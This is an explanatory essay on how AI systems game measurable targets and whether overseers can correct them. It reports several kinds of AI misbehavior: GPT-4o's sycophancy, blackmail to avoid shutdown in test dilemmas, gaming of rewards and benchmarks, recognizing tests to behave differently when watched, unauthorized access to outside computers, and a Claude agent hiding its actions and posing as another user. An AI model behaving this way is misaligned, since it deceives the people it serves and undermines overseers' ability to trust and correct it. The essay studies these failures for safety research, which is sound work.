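Christiano agrees with the optimists that, "for a while", people will recognize such problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. But he expects the automated systems to become too complex for people to repair by reasoning. People would then have to find repairs by trial and error too, and judge them by something measurable. For example, if a city used a second AI system to inspect the first and rewarded it for the number of faults it resolved, the second system could game that number too.

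Christiano expects that systems with measurable targets will eventually work against any large-scale reform. He thinks most people might never agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while.

The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well on tests of good behavior, because passing them helps it gain influence. Removing these systems requires someone who understands more than they do, and Christiano doubts that people will keep that advantage.

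### Dantzig's diet

An early critic of the essay replied that people have faced this problem before and handled it easily. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best solution to many planning problems. He later used it to plan his diet. He wanted to feel full on few calories, and he measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures he settled for a common-sense diet.

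On this view, people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. Decades of computer use haven't made anyone forget the things that programs can't measure. At the end of the 2010s, the critic also saw no sign that machine learning was causing the drift Christiano predicted.

Other skeptics add that organizations that chase bad proxies suffer for it. A company that maximizes this year's revenue by annoying its customers may go bankrupt before a more patient competitor does. Christiano answers that AI will make measurable goals easier to achieve, so organizations that pursue them will tend to grow faster and control more of the world's resources.

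Dantzig's example is weaker than it looks, because his program only gave advice, which could do no harm until he drank the vinegar. A system that sends messages, moves money or directs patrols can do harm before anyone has read its plan. The diet was also obviously absurd. If the program had recommended pleasant meals that were slightly low in a vitamin, Dantzig might have followed its advice for years.

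### Why people might notice and still not act

People may notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five mechanisms that could keep society tied to AI systems with bad targets. Several resemble the obstacles to abandoning credit ratings and other gamed metrics.

Suppose police departments use an AI system to plan patrols and handle complaints, and judge it by reported crime. A chief who switches it off will see reported crime rise and may lose the job, so no chief wants to be the first to do it. The company that sells the system lobbies against restrictions. The official figures keep improving, so citizens who suspect a problem have little evidence to offer. Clarke calls these mechanisms short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity, and expects them to delay a correction.

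Dependency and opposition could make the delay permanent. If the police went 20 years without training anyone to plan patrols, the city might be unable to manage without the system. The system might also obstruct reform, because being switched off would lower its score. Clarke points out that it could do this without a long-term plan. A system that only minimizes today's complaints could give better protection to people who don't complain.

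Clarke finds historical precedents for all five. In New Zealand, for example, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. A tribe that refused risked defeat by its armed neighbors, and trade made the Māori richer at first. But the land sales let more settlers arrive, and the settlers later took control through confiscation and war. Such cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they prevail, because Clarke chose cases in which they did. Clarke leaves the search for counterexamples to future work and calls the evidence far from decisive.

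Clarke also discusses CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime. Officers under-reported crime to improve their figures. In one year, by Clarke's account, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers the true fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks the gaming came to light because human institutions are fairly easy to inspect. Investigators could ask the officers what they had done, but an AI system's reasons may be much harder to find out.

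### What a training run cannot notice

Employers drop uninformative signals because they want capable staff, but a training run has no such motive. The model produces responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. If flattery earns a higher rating than accuracy, each round makes flattery more common until a person changes the reward or stops the run.

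Users who learn from outcomes rely less on a gamed score, which discourages further gaming. But the software in a training run never compares ratings with the goal they are meant to measure, so gaming slows only when developers discover it.

AI developers have one advantage over a single employer, who can hardly change how applicants behave. A developer sets the reward for its own model, so it gets the full benefit of choosing one that is harder to game. But developers also compete for customers, who may like what the gaming produces.

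### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

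As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward gives an accurate answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the accurate answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total and the ratings make up the rest, the accurate answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If the main reward's share falls to 50%, the flattering answer leads by 7 to 6.5. Training reinforces the higher-scoring answer, so a moderate change in how the rewards are weighted can reverse how a model behaves.

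The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial also measured thumbs-up ratings and which answers users preferred, so it shared the new reward's bias and could not serve as an audit measure. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users in the trial liked the model, and the company had no test for sycophancy that could have shown whether the testers were right.

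OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on a Thursday and by Sunday had concluded from early use that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the earlier behavior but could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases because of testers' doubts, even when the numbers look good. Its account appeared four days after the rollback began, so it is evidence of a quick repair but came too early to show whether the repair would last.

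This case supports the optimists more than any other in AI, but the conditions were favorable because ordinary users could see the fault and OpenAI had an older version ready. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a future without that option, in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. Nobody else would be available to do the work, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to prevent a rollback.

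### Two coding benchmarks in one year

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that engineers selected from open-source software projects. The model is given the existing code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

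OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that failed all 82 tasks and solved everything else would have scored about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Other scores were too high because the tasks and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. Given a few hints, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The best score had risen by only six percentage points in the previous six months, so memorized answers could have been enough to cause the rise, though this doesn't prove that they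 did.

This could happen without anyone cheating. OpenAI uses coding scores in its own safety decisions, so it has a reason to want them to be accurate, but it also reports them when it releases a model. As a company whose models are scored, it lost little by abandoning a benchmark on which there were few points left to gain.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks and showed less evidence of memorized solutions. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

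If that estimate is right, only 70% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Models did get better at coding in those eight months, but the scores can't show by how much.

To replace it, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models, and did not name another public one. Private tasks are harder for models to memorize, but they cost more and are harder for outsiders to check.

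The second audit also gives an early look at the step Christiano worries about, in which AI takes over the repair work. OpenAI had AI agents investigate suspicious tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately asked five engineers to review each one. The process with agents identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. The largest disagreement was over lax tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If the engineers were right, the agents most often missed lax tests, which make AI models look better than they are.

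OpenAI is more hopeful, arguing that AI now makes it practical to find flaws that would once have been too expensive to look for. Both points can be true, since the agents helped and the engineers still caught what the agents missed.

### When training fixes only the test

Tests of behavior can fail less visibly than coding benchmarks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behavior in its Claude models.

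They began with the obvious remedy and generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each giving the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model refused the unethical option. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

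Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The test results alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic used this kind of training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. The model hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

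Training on examples quite unlike the test worked better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. A data set one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one improved test results by the same amount, and the model trained on it also did better on the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

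These results are the best evidence in AI that a better method can advance the goal and also raise the score. Kutasov and colleagues note that their audits cover a finite set of failures, and they do not claim that this training would stop a model from learning to game rewards that encourage gaming.

An audit can also become less reliable if developers use it to choose between methods. Suppose a company tries 20 training methods, none of which changes a model's true misbehavior rate of 10%, and tests each resulting model on 100 scenarios. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will misbehave in only about 5% of them. If the company chooses that model's method, the audit result will understate the misbehavior rate, even though the company never trained on the audit. Testing the model on new scenarios would reveal the error.

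More generally, penalizing the visible signs of misbehavior can remove the signs and leave the behavior.

### Models that recognize tests

A model's behavior in a test is weak evidence of its behavior in ordinary use if the model can detect the test. Similarly, car manufacturers could prepare for the old fuel test because it followed a fixed pattern.

Models' awareness of being tested became a practical problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The outside evaluator Apollo Research drew no firm conclusion about the model's behavior because the model so often recognized that it was being tested. In Anthropic's own assessment, the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

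Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other situations. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will observe misbehavior in 1% of all tests. They would get the same result from a model that recognizes no tests and misbehaves 1% of the time. To tell the two apart, they would need to know how many tests the model recognized, which its own comments don't reliably show.

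METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Even so, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehavior was "very low but not negligible".

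Developers can make tests more realistic. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its automated auditing tool with 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make tests harder for models to recognize. But a more capable model may notice smaller differences between a test and real use, so evaluators may have to keep making tests more realistic.

Developers can also examine what models did when they had access to real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. It found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have been able to reach the internet. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

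Anthropic therefore did not know about that incident when it released the model, or when METR published its review in March. Detection took about seven months, compared with a few days for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Millions of people encountered the sycophancy directly, but evidence of the break-in was in a record that someone had to think to search.

### The debate in late 2026

Christiano had become much more worried by November 2026, when he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development. He also called the previous three to six months of progress extremely alarming.

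Part of Christiano's concern is that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his example of a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second account, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the change was reasonable.

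The example shows how far a model may go to reach a target, but evaluators caught it. Christiano's estimate of even odds is his own judgment about many uncertain steps, and no case of gaming leads directly to such a figure.

According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also expects that fixing gamed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current method better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. That would hand the repair work to AI, as he feared in his 2019 essay, though perhaps within years instead of gradually across a whole society.

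Optimists can point to a good record of correction. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update within days and abandoned two coding benchmarks in 2026, including one it had recommended that year. Anthropic found that its first remedy for blackmail by its models was too narrow and replaced it with training that also improved results on a separate audit. Self-interest is enough to motivate such corrections, because a company that misjudges its own models makes worse products and takes risks it does not understand.

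A list of corrected errors includes only the errors someone found. Developers can estimate how many they miss by planting faults and counting how many their auditors catch. If auditors catch 16 of 20 planted faults and find 40 real ones, they have probably missed about 10 real ones. Anthropic has tried something similar by training models to sabotage its work and checking whether its audits would catch them. The audits caught an overt saboteur, but a model that hides its intentions would be harder to find, so an estimate of missed faults based on overt cases would be too low.
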